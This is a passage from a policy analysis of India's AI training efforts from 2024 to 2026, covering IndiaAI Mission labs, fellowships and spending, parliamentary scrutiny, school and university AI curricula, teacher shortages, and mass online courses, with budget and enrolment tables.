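Official statements also suggest that expansion had stalled. Shine lists the 27 NIELIT labs as operational by July 2025, though IndiaAI only approved them that month, according to a headline in the paper's list of sources. In July 2026, Vaishnaw told Parliament that the government had established 27 labs, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). He may have left out the labs in Delhi and those set up with Intel, but either way he reported no progress beyond the NIELIT labs.

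The programme had launched 31 of its planned 570 labs, or 5.4 per cent, which puts the labs about as far behind as the fellowships. It had also missed its target of setting up 120 labs in 2025–26 alone. Sachdeva nevertheless concludes that the labs are ahead of target, at 114.8 per cent, a figure that compares all 31 labs with the target of 27 for NIELIT labs alone.

A launched lab is useful only if people complete its courses. Sachdeva gives figures for two of the four.

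| Course | Registered | Trained | Certified | Certified out of every 1,000 registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data annotation | 2,611 | 1,552 | 549 | 210 |
| Data curation | 2,933 | 1,609 | 700 | 239 |
| Both | 5,544 | 3,161 | 1,249 | 225 |

More than four in ten of those who registered had not completed the training, and fewer than half of those who completed it had a certificate. Some were probably still studying or waiting for an assessment, so the final certification rate may be higher. So far, the courses have certified a smaller share of students than the fourth phase of PMKVY, in which 55.1% of those who enrolled gained a certificate. Some students may also have registered for both courses, in which case the table overstates the number of people.

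The 31 labs averaged about 179 registrations and 40 certificates each. There are no matching figures for jobs. Sachdeva calls the programme promising but says that no one can confirm an effect on employment without data on outcomes.

### What the Mission has spent

| Rs crore | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's request | 551.75 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Budget estimate | 551.75 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
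| Revised estimate | 173 | 800 | – |
| Actual | 19.24 | 256.86 (to 31 December 2025) | – |

By the end of 2025, more than a third of the way through its five years, the IndiaAI Mission had spent Rs 276 crore ($29 million), or 2.7 per cent of its total outlay. It spent 3.5 per cent of its budget estimate in its first full financial year and 13 per cent in the first nine months of the next. These figures, from the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, cover all seven of the Mission's components together.

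The ministry would have had to spend more than twice as much in the last three months of 2025–26 as in the previous nine to use up that year's revised estimate. If it did so and also spent the full Rs 1,000 crore for 2026–27, it would have used about Rs 1,819 crore ($190 million), or 18 per cent of the outlay, by March 2027, with about two years left to spend the rest.

The finance ministry cut MeitY's budget during 2025–26 because several of its schemes, including the Mission, had spent little in the first half of the year. MeitY then asked for Rs 2,000 crore for 2026–27 and received half. MeitY told the committee that it would ask for more during the year, and that the finance ministry bases allocations partly on past spending.

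The halved budget need not limit training. If FutureSkills received its usual 8.5 per cent of Rs 1,000 crore, it would have Rs 85 crore ($8.9 million) for the year. That is less than the Rs 110 crore a year it needs on average to use its full allocation, but much more than its work so far has required. Funding the 27 NIELIT labs at their full three-year rate and all the undergraduate and postgraduate fellows selected by the 2026 count would cost about Rs 24 crore ($2.5 million). Doctoral fellows would add to that. The programme has so far had difficulty finding fellows and opening labs, and a larger budget alone would not solve either problem.

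Other parts of the Mission have moved faster, with far larger budgets. By December 2025 the Mission had 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, against an original target of 10,000, according to PIB. It had planned to support 15 to 20 AI models and by November 2026 had approved 20, which 12 start-ups were developing, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). The government can increase computing capacity by signing contracts with a few suppliers, while the talent component requires it to work with hundreds of colleges and thousands of individual students.

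### Parliament's criticism and the ministry's explanation

The parliamentary committee questioned MeitY officials on 24 February 2026, a week after Vaishnaw's interview with the Associated Press. Its chairman, Nishikant Dubey, asked why the Mission's funding had been halved and why so many schemes spent so little. Members also asked for measurable targets for "re-skilling" and "work force transition" across the ministry's programmes. The minister's statements at the summit had included no such targets. Dubey gave the ministry ten days to reply in writing to any questions its officials could not answer on the spot.

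In the recommendations it presented to Parliament on 16 March, the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology criticised the Mission's finances. It noted that the Mission had spent only 32 per cent of its revised estimate by the end of December, and asked why spending was low. It also included the Mission among programmes that had suffered "massive pruning of funds", and regretted that MeitY had failed to convince the finance ministry to give it the money it asked for.

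In its main recommendation on the Mission, the committee raised the high cost of computing hardware, delays in global supply chains, the power and water that data centres use, and the tax holiday for foreign cloud companies. It also had concerns about the development of an Indian AI model, and it told the ministry to consult academics, environmentalists and budget experts. Its list of the Mission's targets included GPUs, models and datasets but not the fellowships or the labs. Elsewhere, it requested a five-year comparison of the ministry's targets for training expenses and scholarships, among other items. It did not turn its members' question about reskilling into a recommendation.

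As a result, the report did not criticise the 2025–26 shortfalls in fellows and labs, although it lists the ministry's targets for that year earlier on. Low spending can have good causes, such as a cheaper contract, so a count of 145 postgraduate fellows against a one-year target of 500 is more direct evidence that a programme is not working as planned.

Officials said spending was low because the Mission was new and first had to set up its organisation, consult interested groups and write operating guidelines. They said work had sped up in recent months, including on training, and that the AI summit in February had also affected when the ministry planned to spend the money.

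This explanation is reasonable for 2024–25, when the Mission was only weeks old at the start of the year. It is weaker for 2025–26, because the fellowships had already begun and the ministry had asked for Rs 2,000 crore for that year, presumably knowing how much preparation remained. The ministry also named five priority areas for 2026–27, which included semiconductors, electronic components and cyber security but not the IndiaAI Mission.

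### What Rs 882.94 crore would pay for

A rough calculation shows whether the component has enough money to meet its targets. It applies the NIELIT rate to all 570 labs and counts each undergraduate and postgraduate fellowship once.

| Item | Number | Cost of each | Total, Rs crore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | 570 | Rs 68.98 lakh | 393 |
| Undergraduate fellowships | 8,000 | Rs 1 lakh | 80 |
| Postgraduate fellowships | 5,000 | Rs 2 lakh | 100 |
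| Left for doctoral fellowships, courses and administration | – | – | 310 |
| Whole component | – | – | 883 |

The labs account for the largest share, about 45 per cent. The 13,000 undergraduate and postgraduate fellowships cost Rs 180 crore ($19 million), about a fifth. If all of the remaining Rs 310 crore ($32 million) went to the 500 doctoral students, it would come to Rs 62 lakh ($65,000) each. The targets are affordable on these assumptions.

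The result depends most on what the labs cost. An ITI or polytechnic already has a building and perhaps some computers, so its lab may cost less than one of NIELIT's. At half the NIELIT rate, the 543 labs in these institutions would cost about Rs 187 crore ($20 million) less. But the grant runs for only three years. If the Mission paid every lab at the same yearly rate for eight years, the cost would rise to about Rs 1,050 crore ($109 million), more than the component's entire budget. The plan therefore works only if colleges or state governments take over the running costs after the third year, or if most of the labs are much cheaper than NIELIT's.

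The fellowships carry less financial risk. If the Rs 2 lakh for postgraduates is paid in each year of a two-year degree, the extra Rs 100 crore would still fit within the remainder.

### A specialist pipeline

The targets are also small compared with the government's other promises. The government promised that a million people would gain AI skills within a year of January 2026. The Mission's 13,500 fellowships, spread over up to eight years, equal 1.35 per cent of that number.

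The labs could reach more people, but not millions. If all 570 opened and each issued as many certificates as the first 31 have on average, they would certify about 23,000 people over a similar period. To reach a million, each lab would need to certify about 1,750 students, more than the whole network had certified by the 2026 count. The ministry also could not fund courses on that scale just by moving money from fellowships. Spending its Rs 882.94 crore on a million people would provide about Rs 8,800 ($92) each, close to what PMKVY spent per certificate in its first three phases, and would leave nothing for labs or fellowships.

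FutureSkills makes more sense as a programme for specialists. The start-ups building Indian AI models need researchers, and several hundred people with doctorates would be a useful addition to a small field. Sachdeva quotes the official vision of turning Indians from "Job Takers to Job Providers" by training people who can create AI products as well as use them. The doctoral fellowships fit that aim best, and they are the part of FutureSkills closest to meeting its target. Their benefits will come slowly, since a student who began in 2025 may not finish before 2030.

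The mission's talent component offers little to IT workers whose jobs AI is changing, because its fellowships require full-time study and its lab courses are for beginners. Vaishnaw's promise to reskill these workers must therefore depend on other programmes.

### Plans for a second Mission

In January 2026 Vaishnaw said the first phase of the Mission would end in five or six months and the government would then move to IndiaAI Mission 2.0. He promised consultations and much more money, according to Deccan Herald's *Centre to roll out India AI Mission 2.0 with bigger funding*. The Mission had been approved for five years, so he was proposing to start its successor about halfway through, when it had spent less than 3 per cent of its money. On 1 February the government's budget gave the existing Mission half of what MeitY had requested.

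The plan's only known talent goal is to provide AI training in 500 universities, which Vaishnaw described before the summit, according to Lokmat Times' *India to expand AI training to 500 universities under AI Mission 2.0* (2026). The training is modelled on a programme in which students at 315 universities design computer chips. The goal does not include a target number of students.

At the February summit Vaishnaw emphasised other aims, saying Mission 2.0 would concentrate on research, wider use of AI and small businesses (TelecomLive, *Union Minster Ashwini Vaishnaw outlines IndiaAI Mission 2.0*, 2026). He also described ready-made AI tools that rural doctors and teachers could use through a shared platform modelled on UPI, India's instant payment system (Onmanorama, 2026). Such tools could change how people work without requiring them to take a course, though a rural doctor would still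 need to learn when to trust them.

The five or six months ended in the summer, but the Cabinet had apparently not approved a second Mission by early December 2026, so the 2024 targets for fellows and labs remain in force. In July Vaishnaw was still reporting to Parliament on the original Mission, and on 9 November Business Standard described it as the current programme, with its original budget and FutureSkills among its components. Some of the companies the Mission supports expected to need another 12 to 15 months to release their models.

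## AI teaching in universities and schools, 2025 to 2026

AI teaching has advanced further in schools than in universities. In April 2026 the Ministry of Education launched an AI curriculum for children from about the age of eight, and teaching was due to begin that summer. Vaishnaw has pledged AI training in 500 universities as part of IndiaAI Mission 2.0, but the plan had no approved budget by early December. Both plans need teachers who know AI, and India has trained few.

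### The pledge to 500 universities

Outlook Business reported that Vaishnaw promised students "structured AI training and access to advanced tools". Lokmat Times reported on 30 January 2026 that companies were deciding the course content so that it would meet the industry's needs. Vaishnaw compared the plan to the universities' digital and telecom laboratories on one occasion and to the chip design programme on another. The comparison with chip design suggests that AI students would build working systems as well as attend lectures. He did not say how long the course would last, whether it would count towards a degree or who would teach it.

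Official statements give several easily confused counts of universities. The earliest comes from ETV Bharat's *IndiaAI Mission Expands Compute Power, Foundation Model Development*.

| Universities | What they have or will have | When officials gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | AI education and training, then being introduced | May 2025 |
| 315 | Chip design programme | January 2026 |
| About 350 | Digital and telecom laboratories | Before the February 2026 summit |
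| 500 | AI training and tools, planned | January and February 2026 |

If the 240 universities of 2025 count towards the 500, the pledge adds only 260.

Vaishnaw did not say who would pay. At the IndiaAI Mission's three-year rate for a NIELIT lab, labs at 500 universities would cost about Rs 345 crore ($36 million), more than IndiaAI FutureSkills would have left after its planned labs and its undergraduate and postgraduate fellowships. The pledge therefore needs new money from a second Mission, the universities or companies. A university that wanted its own AI chips would probably need far more than the NIELIT rate.

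Before the summit, Outlook Business reported that the event would include providing AI infrastructure to the 500 universities. At the summit, however, Vaishnaw said AI devices for students to learn with would come in the next version of the Mission, according to Morung Express' *AI devices for educational institutions, $200 billion infra push* (2026). In June, he announced plans for an AI learning facility at MNIT Jaipur, an engineering institute, according to Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Inaugurates Makers Lab At MNIT Jaipur* (2026).

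By early December the government had apparently not published the number of universities equipped under the pledge. In July a junior minister told Parliament about 543 Data and AI Labs, according to *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026), but these belong to a separate programme for Industrial Training Institutes (ITIs) and polytechnics.

### Degrees and college courses

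At the summit, Vaishnaw also said that institutions would receive revised curricula soon after it ended. Ten days later he asked state governments to reorient college courses towards AI, according to *Ashwini Vaishnaw Calls For Education Overhaul To Secure India's Lead* (Rahul M, 2026). He needs their help because states fund or supervise most of India's public universities. The technical education regulator, AICTE, can revise engineering courses, but that would not change courses for history or literature students.

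Several leading institutions have announced AI degrees. In February 2026 the Indian Institute of Management (IIM) in Lucknow, one of the national business schools, launched undergraduate and postgraduate AI programmes. Sundararajan (2026) reported in *Bodhan AI Centre 'NCPI of education', says Dharmendra Pradhan* that IIM Jammu and a university in Bangkok had announced a joint MBA in AI and business analytics. These institutions are selective, and their graduates already have good prospects.

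The government is also adding places at the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the leading public engineering institutes. In the 2025 budget it promised facilities for 6,500 more students at five of the newer IITs, according to the Ministry of Education's *Union Education Minister Lauds Historic Budget 2025-26* (2025). That would add about 5 per cent to the 135,000 students then at all 23. The places cover all subjects, so the increase in AI graduates will be smaller.

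### Labs and fellowships that the press attributed to the 2026 budget

Business Today reported that the 2026 budget proposed 15,000 AI labs in schools and 10,000 new technology fellowships at institutions such as the IITs. Neither claim matches what the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, told Parliament on 1 February.

Sitharaman proposed "AVGC Content Creator Labs" in 15,000 secondary schools and 500 colleges, according to the debate record of the Lok Sabha (2026), the lower house. AVGC stands for animation, visual effects, gaming and comics, an industry that she said would need two million professionals by 2030. The labs are intended to train people to make media for studios and games companies, though students may well use AI tools in them. The 500 colleges appear to be unrelated to Vaishnaw's 500 universities.

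The fellowships date from the 2025 budget. They match its 10,000 PM Research Fellowships, which the government planned to award over five years for technological research at the IITs and the Indian Institute of Science. AI is only one of the fields they can support. Sitharaman did not mention them in her 2026 speech, and they are missing from the Ministry of Education's summary of that year's budget, *Yuva Shakti Driven Budget 2026-27*. India's World's *Budget 2026 and AI* described the labs correctly but listed the fellowships as new.

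### The Education to Employment and Enterprise Standing Committee

Sitharaman proposed a High-Powered "Education to Employment and Enterprise" Standing Committee, whose mandate covers the reskilling of IT workers. She asked it to recommend ways for India to reach a 10 per cent share of the global services market by 2047, and to assess how AI would affect jobs and skills.

Its terms of reference, which Storyboard18's *Budget 2026* printed, are more specific. The committee is to propose measures for:

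- putting AI into the curriculum from school level onwards
- upgrading the state institutes that train teachers
- upskilling and reskilling technology professionals and engineers
- using AI to match workers with jobs and training.

Nidhi Chibber, the chief executive of NITI Aayog, chairs the committee. Its members include the secretaries of eight central ministries and departments and the chief secretaries of Andhra Pradesh, Bihar, Maharashtra and Uttar Pradesh, according to KNN India's *FISME Joins NITI Aayog Panel To Bridge Education, Jobs And Entrepreneurship Gap* (2026). All three ministries that share responsibility for AI training have seats, so the committee could coordinate work they now do separately. The published list also includes five industry bodies, among them Nasscom, but no trade union.

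The committee first met on 22 May 2026, almost four months after the budget. Members discussed youth employment, the match between education and skills, and the adoption of new technologies, according to Education21's *First meeting of the High Powered 'Education to Employment and Enterprise'* (2026). The account includes no decisions and no deadline for recommendations, and the committee had apparently published no recommendations by early December. The education minister had launched the new AI school curriculum seven weeks before the first meeting, without waiting for the committee's advice.

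### The Centre of Excellence in AI for education

The government announced the centre, the fourth of its kind, in the 2025 budget with Rs 500 crore ($52 million). The first three, for health, agriculture and sustainable cities, share Rs 990 crore ($103 million) over five years, according to CeRAI's *Announcements on AI in the 2025-26 Union Budget*. They began slowly, using Rs 16 crore of the Rs 35 crore allocated for 2023–24.

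The education centre opened a year after its announcement. Dharmendra Pradhan, the education minister, launched it on 12 February 2026 under the name Bodhan AI, according to the Ministry of Education's *Bharat Bodhan AI Conclave 2026 kicks off at Bharat Mandapam* (2026). Bodhan AI is a non-profit company based at IIT Madras. Its budget for 2026–27 is Rs 100 crore ($10 million), according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Bets on Digital Public Infrastructure Model for Education AI*.

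Bodhan AI builds software for teaching any subject. In *ChatGPT for education?* (Sheena Sachdeva, 2026), V. Kamakoti, the director of IIT Madras, compared it to UPI, which runs behind several companies' payment apps. In his example, a teacher might use a private company's app to record a child reading aloud. The app would send the recording to Bodhan AI's system, which would analyse the child's pronunciation and fluency and return feedback in the child's language. States and start-ups would build the apps, and Bodhan AI would provide the AI models and computing power.

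Kamakoti expected the system to be ready within six months and to start in four states, though none had made a formal commitment. He also promised a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, meant to be as effective as ChatGPT. By September the centre had released four smaller tools for speech recognition, speech generation, translation and reading printed text in 22 to 27 Indian languages. It had also launched a tutoring chatbot for Classes 6 to 12 and an assistant that drafts lesson plans and tests for teachers to check, according to DT Next's *Bodhan AI launches 4 open models for multilingual education*.

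This was close to Kamakoti's timetable, although the general-purpose model was not among the four. The tools could help children learn mathematics or science in a language they speak at home. They do not train AI specialists, and any effect on the workforce will come through better general schooling.

### AI in the school curriculum

The Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE), a national board that sets curricula and examinations for its affiliated schools, already offered AI to older pupils. Its schools can teach a 15-hour module from Class 6, and pupils can choose AI as a subject in Classes 9 to 12. In 2024–25, more than 790,000 pupils in Classes 9 and 10 chose it (Careers360, *Over 7.9 lakh class 9, 10 CBSE students opted for AI subject*, 2024).

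| Classes | Usual age | Pupils taking AI | Schools | Pupils per school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 | 14 to 16 | 790,999 | 4,538 | 174 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 to 18 | 50,343 | 944 | 53 |

For every 16 pupils who took AI in Classes 9 and 10, only one took it in the last two years of school, when pupils specialise and prepare for university entrance examinations. Most pupils who start the subject therefore do not continue it at school, though some may return to it at university.

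The new curriculum extends AI teaching down to Class 3. Pradhan launched it on 1 April 2026, and CBSE told its schools the same day to introduce it in the 2026–27 school year (CBSE, 2026). The younger classes spend 50 hours a year on it and the older ones 100, according to StudiesToday's *Computational Thinking and AI on Class 3 to 8 Syllabus*.

Most of this time goes to computational thinking, which means solving problems in the systematic way that programming requires. Children use mathematical games, puzzles and worksheets to practise breaking a large problem into smaller parts, finding patterns and reading charts. Teachers assess them through written puzzles and group activities, and keep a journal of their progress, according to the Ministry of Education's *Aligned with 'AI for Education, AI in Education'* (2026). Students start learning about AI in Class 6. This order is sensible because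 step-by-step reasoning will still be useful when today's AI products are obsolete.

CBSE planned to introduce the curriculum without new teachers or costly devices, according to its *Budget Session 2026* (2026), a set of draft replies to questions from members of Parliament. Existing teachers would cover the material within their present subjects, and the board would supply handbooks and worksheets. For these reasons, it had not estimated the cost or proposed a system for evaluating the results. The draft was for a sitting on 1 April and still described the curriculum as subject to approval, although Pradhan launched it that day.

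Without an evaluation, the ministry will not know whether the children learn anything from the extra hours. It will also struggle to find out how many schools teach the material properly, since a school can easily relabel a mathematics lesson as computational thinking.

Teaching was to start after the formal launch. In May Sanjay Kumar, the ministry's top official for schools, said teachers would train during the summer break and begin teaching when schools reopened, according to News On AIR's *NCERT & CBSE jointly introduced computational thinking and AI curriculum* (2026). NCERT, the national body that writes model textbooks, was preparing AI books for Classes 9 to 12.

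The government has said all schools will teach AI from Class 3, but CBSE's instructions apply only to its own schools. Most Indian schools follow state boards, which decide what to adopt. States are also responsible for any AI laboratories in the schools they run, according to SuperKalam (2026), an exam preparation site that summarised a government release.

### The shortage of trained teachers

The ministry expected the main difficulty to be reaching India's more than ten million schoolteachers. The Week's *Centre to introduce AI in school curriculum from Class 3 onwards* (2025) reported that officials wanted teachers and pupils ready within two to three years.

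CBSE trained just over 10,000 teachers in its AI curriculum between 2019 and August 2025, according to Careers360. That is about one in every thousand teachers in the country. It is also roughly one for every two of the 18,839 CBSE schools that offered some AI teaching in August 2025, assuming all the trained teachers still teach in those schools. In 2025–26 just over 9,000 teachers attended CBSE's courses in AI and many other practical subjects combined, according to a government reply to Parliament reported by DT Next.

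The largest official response is AI Literacy for Teachers, a programme through which Bodhan AI aims to train one million teachers by 2027. DT Next's *IIT Madras* reported that the first public group was due to start on Teachers' Day, 5 September 2026, after pilots in centrally run and state schools. If the deadline is the end of 2027, the programme has about 16 months and must train more than 60,000 teachers a month, compared with fewer than 1,000 a month reached by CBSE's courses in 2025–26.

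Even if the programme succeeds, it will do little to increase the number of teachers who can teach AI. It shows teachers how to use AI to plan lessons, write tests, translate material and handle paperwork. A teacher could complete it without being able to explain to a class how an AI model learns from data.

Other training is closer to the new curriculum. CBSE made computational thinking and AI the theme of its teacher training for 2026–27, according to NDTV's *CBSE introduces AI curriculum for Classes 3 to 8*. By December 2025, NCERT had begun training teachers to make videos and online lessons on the subject (Kashmir Life's *Centre Launches Nationwide AI Teacher-Training Push Ahead of New CBSE Curriculum Rollout*). In August 2026 CBSE and IIT Gandhinagar planned to start an eight-part online series for teachers and pupils, beginning with an episode on teaching AI with matchboxes. Participants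 who do the homework can buy a certificate for Rs 200 (about $2), according to NDTV's *CBSE To Launch AI, STEM Online Programme For Teachers, Students*.

Short online courses may be enough to prepare teachers for Class 3, where a good mathematics teacher with a handbook can run most of the activities, but not for Classes 11 and 12, where pupils need a teacher who can program and understands statistics.

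Universities need lecturers with still more expertise, and they compete for them with technology companies that usually pay more. The IndiaAI Mission's doctoral fellowships could eventually produce some lecturers, but the 228 fellows selected by the 2026 count are fewer than one for every two of the 500 universities, and many will choose industry. Vaishnaw's plan will therefore probably depend on recorded lectures, visiting staff from companies or retrained lecturers from other departments.

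### When a new curriculum reaches the labour market

A university usually applies a new syllabus only to students who join after it takes effect. The timeline below is for a student who started a four-year engineering degree in 2026, and it rests on the favourable assumption that the college had already revised its courses.

| Academic year | The student | Other plans at that time |
|---|---|---|
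| 2026–27 | First year, mostly mathematics, science and basic programming | India still has no approved Mission 2.0 in early December 2026 |
| 2027–28 | Second year, core engineering courses | Vaishnaw's two-year period for $200 billion of AI investment ends in February 2028 |
| 2028–29 | Third year, first specialised AI courses | The five-year term of the first IndiaAI Mission ends |
| 2029–30 | Final year, project work and job interviews | |
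| Mid-2030 | Starts work | |

If the college adopts the new syllabus in 2027, its first graduates will start work in 2031. A child who began the Class 3 curriculum in 2026 will finish school in 2036 and a four-year degree in 2040.

Universities could get results sooner by offering an AI course to students near the end of their degrees. A final-year student who took one in autumn 2026 could use it in a job by mid-2027. In the short term, facilities at the 500 universities would be most useful if they were open to these students, whatever their subject. Vaishnaw has not said whether they will be.

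## Short courses and online platforms for millions of learners, 2026

Short online courses have grown faster than any other part of India's AI training. By August 2026, more than 2.65 million people had completed YUVA AI for All, a free government course that takes about four hours. Longer training has reached far fewer people; PMKVY, the government's skills training scheme, had certified 25,466 in AI job roles by the end of June.

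A person can finish a short online course within days, while a degree takes years. Each additional learner also adds little cost, which helps explain why ministers can promise these courses to millions.

### MeitY's five-year skills scheme

MeitY pays for much of its training through the Capacity Building and Skill Development Scheme, which covers electronics and IT in general and is separate from the IndiaAI Mission. The scheme aims to reach 15 million learners (1.5 crore) by 2030, a quarter of them from smaller cities. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology published the ministry's targets for each type of training.

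| Type of training | Learners in 2026–27 | Learners in 2030–31 | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills for employment | 600,000 | 1.2 million | 5 million |
| Livelihoods and awareness | 300,000 | 1 million | 3.5 million |
| Professional development, including reskilling and teacher training | 300,000 | 700,000 | 2.5 million |
| Courses for women, disadvantaged groups and older people | 300,000 | 600,000 | 2.5 million |
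| Specialists in niche areas | 300,000 | 300,000 | 1.5 million |
| Total | 1.8 million | 3.8 million | 15 million |

Members of the committee had asked for measurable reskilling targets, and the professional development row is the closest the ministry came to setting one. The row accounts for a sixth of the 15 million learners the ministry aims to "cover", and it combines reskilling with upskilling, first-time training and courses for teachers. The scheme will therefore prepare fewer than 2.5 million workers for a different job, perhaps far fewer. "Cover" could also include people who enrol but don't finish.

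The government gave the scheme Rs 600 crore ($63 million) for 2026–27, the full amount MeitY requested. That is about Rs 3,300 ($35) for each of the year's 1.8 million learners, if all the money goes to courses. If the budget stayed the same until 2030–31, the amount per learner would fall to about Rs 1,600 ($16).

Less than Rs 3,300 is available for each learner because the scheme also supports doctoral students in electronics and IT, trains chip designers and reimburses the fees of students from disadvantaged castes and tribes. It is also meant to strengthen five training centres a year. The ministry can reach 1.8 million people on this budget only if most of them take cheap online courses. It also plans some more intensive training, including free IT and electronics courses for 50,040 unemployed young people in Bihar, Jharkhand, Odisha and West Bengal over three years.

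Unlike the IndiaAI Mission, the scheme spends most of what it receives. It spent Rs 476 crore ($50 million) in 2024–25, or 89 per cent of its revised estimate. In the first nine months of 2025–26 it spent Rs 497 crore ($52 million), or 99 per cent, leaving less than Rs 3 crore for the last three months. A larger budget for the scheme could plausibly pay for more training.

The committee wanted more of the training to continue after central funding ended. It recommended building permanent teaching capacity in upgraded institutions and giving priority to local-language courses suited to women, disadvantaged castes and tribes, people with disabilities and older people.

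### FutureSkills Prime

The online platform FutureSkills Prime is one of the scheme's main projects. "Prime" stands for Programme for Re-skilling/Up-skilling of IT Manpower for Employability. The platform offers more than 500 self-paced courses, according to IANS's *FutureSkills PRIME benefits over 15.78 lakh candidates in IT sector*. The courses cover ten technologies, including AI, cyber security and blockchain.

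Its allocation rose from Rs 55.97 crore ($5.8 million) in 2024–25 to Rs 98.48 crore ($10 million) in 2025–26 and Rs 137.17 crore ($14 million) in 2026–27, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Records 6,339 Enrolments Under FutureSkills PRIME, 3,630 Certified*. The 2026–27 allocation is 23 per cent of the whole scheme's budget.

Official counts of FutureSkills PRIME learners are hard to reconcile. The table's figures for July 2024 come from IANS's *Over 18.56 lakh sign up for IT Ministry's skilling initiative*, those for July 2025 from Bose's *Government surpasses digital literacy goal* (2025), and those for 18 December 2025 from Lokmat Times (2025). The August 2026 figures come from a parliamentary reply reported in Kashmir Life's *786 Jammu Kashmir Candidates Trained in AI, 416 Certified Under FutureSkills PRIME*.

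| Date | Signed up on the platform | Enrolled in a course or trained | Completed a course |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 1.86 million | – | 337,000 |
| July 2025 | – | 2.28 million | – |
| 10 December 2025 | – | 1.58 million ("benefitted") | – |
| 18 December 2025 | 1.86 million | 865,000 | 337,000 |
| August 2026 | 3.4 million | 2.3 million | 1.3 million |

In December 2025, the government gave Parliament the same sign-up and completion figures it had given in July 2024. These were almost certainly out of date, since the number enrolled in July 2025 was already higher than the sign-up figure given to Parliament. The July 2025 figure probably counts sign-ups too, because it is close to the number enrolled a year later.

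The August 2026 count is the most useful because it separates sign-ups, enrolments and completions. Of every 1,000 people who had signed up, about 680 had enrolled in a course and 380 had completed one, up from about 180 completions in July 2024. Completions rose by about 960,000 between the two counts. The platform's allocations for 2024–25 and 2025–26 come to roughly Rs 1,600 ($17) for each additional completion, though actual spending may differ. The four-hour YUVA course joined the platform in January 2026 and probably accounts for part of the increase. If so, a typical completion now represents less study than it did in 2024.

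Women make up 41 per cent of participants. People from smaller cities make up 86 per cent, so the wider scheme's goal of 25 per cent from such places is easy to meet online. Tamil Nadu had 161,190 learners in AI and big data over three years, more than Maharashtra and Telangana combined. Karnataka had only 46,534, although its capital, Bengaluru, is the centre of the IT industry. This may be because many learners are students, whom colleges can enrol in large groups. The published counts do not separate students from employed IT workers, the group the ministry named the programme for.

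FutureSkills Prime also has a smaller classroom programme, run by 22 centres belonging to NIELIT and C-DAC, MeitY's computing research body. They have taught more than 40,400 people at over 420 bootcamps, an average of about 96 at each. They have also trained 2,367 trainers and more than 32,000 government officials, including 5,821 in AI or big data.

### YUVA AI for All and the promise to a million people

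The programme for a million people that Vaishnaw launched in Rajasthan in January 2026 is officially called the National AI Literacy Program. Its main course is YUVA AI for All, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *YUVA AI for All a significant step towards democratising access* (2026). Press reports sometimes present the million learners and the course as separate schemes, but adding their numbers together counts the same people twice.

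The course lasts a little over four hours and requires no technical background. It has five parts:

- what AI is
- the technology behind it
- using AI to learn, create, think and plan
- ethics
- the future of AI.

The ministry planned to offer the course in 11 Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Assamese. Learners can take it on FutureSkills Prime, on DIKSHA (the government's platform for schools) and on several private sites. Those who finish receive a certificate from the ministry and Nasscom's skills council, according to National Skills Network's *YUVA AI for All Explained*.

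Vaishnaw said at the launch that people should understand what AI is, how it works and how to use it responsibly. He expected small businesses in particular to become more productive by using it in their daily work. Teaching these basics is a much more modest aim than retraining programmers, and a four-hour course is better suited to it.

The government passed its target of one million well ahead of schedule. Kashmir Life reported in August that the course had more than 2.65 million completions after about seven months. Completion is a stricter measure than enrolment. However, the total includes people of any age, and some are government employees who took the course on their own training platform.

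A government paper published by PIB in February gave the target as ten million citizens, up from one million in January. In August, the course was about a quarter of the way to the higher target.

### The prime minister's target of ten million

In his Independence Day address on 15 August 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised that within a year "we will train one crore (10 million) young people in AI skills", according to Xinhua's *India's Modi announces nationwide AI-skilling program on 80th Independence Day* (2026). The Pioneer's *Modi unveils AI skilling push for one crore youth* (2026) reports a weaker promise, that the government will "work to provide" the training, though the difference may be only in the translation.

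Business Standard's *PM Modi announces AI training for 10 million youth* (2026) described the plan as a sharp expansion of existing efforts. The target of 10 million is more than five times the number of people MeitY's skills scheme is supposed to reach across all subjects in 2026–27. Modi gave no budget or course length in the remarks that Xinhua and The Pioneer quoted, and the cost depends almost entirely on the course length.

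Training ten million people at PMKVY's earlier cost of about Rs 8,400 per certificate would cost Rs 8,400 crore ($875 million), 14 times the annual budget of MeitY's scheme. An online course of a few hours would cost a tiny fraction of that. YUVA AI for All averaged about 380,000 completions a month between January and August, and would need about 830,000 a month to reach ten million new learners in a year. The government could reach that rate with a large publicity campaign and help from schools, colleges and states, but it has too few trainers and training centres to put nearly as many people through courses that prepare them for jobs.

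### AI courses for government employees

iGOT Karmayogi, the training platform for government employees, had 17 million registered users and 218 courses on AI and other new technologies by July 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Prioritising AI, Digital Skills Training for Civil Servants* (2026).

Kashmir Life reported that the courses had more than 33 million completions by August, but that only 6.1 million officials had completed at least one AI course. If those officials accounted for all the completions, each would have finished more than five courses on average. The number of completions is therefore a poor guide to the number of people trained.

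Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* gives an earlier 2026 count of 5.38 million completions. A sixfold increase within months would be very unusual. Departments may have pressed their staff to take courses, or the government may have changed which courses it counts.

Officials who process applications or answer complaints can use this training immediately, and the public benefits if they work faster or make fewer mistakes. But the training does not help private-sector IT workers whose jobs are at risk.

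### AI courses from the skills ministry

The skills ministry, MSDE, launched its own basic AI programme, SOAR (Skilling for AI Readiness), in July 2025 for school pupils, teachers, working professionals and other adults. Learners take short courses and earn a small certificate, or "micro-credential", for each.

SOAR enrolled more than 159,000 people in its first six months, and "thousands" had earned certificates, according to The People Management. The ministry published a fairly exact number for enrolments but only a vague one for certificates, which suggests that the number of certificates was low. Ten thousand certificates, for example, would equal about 6 per cent of enrolments.

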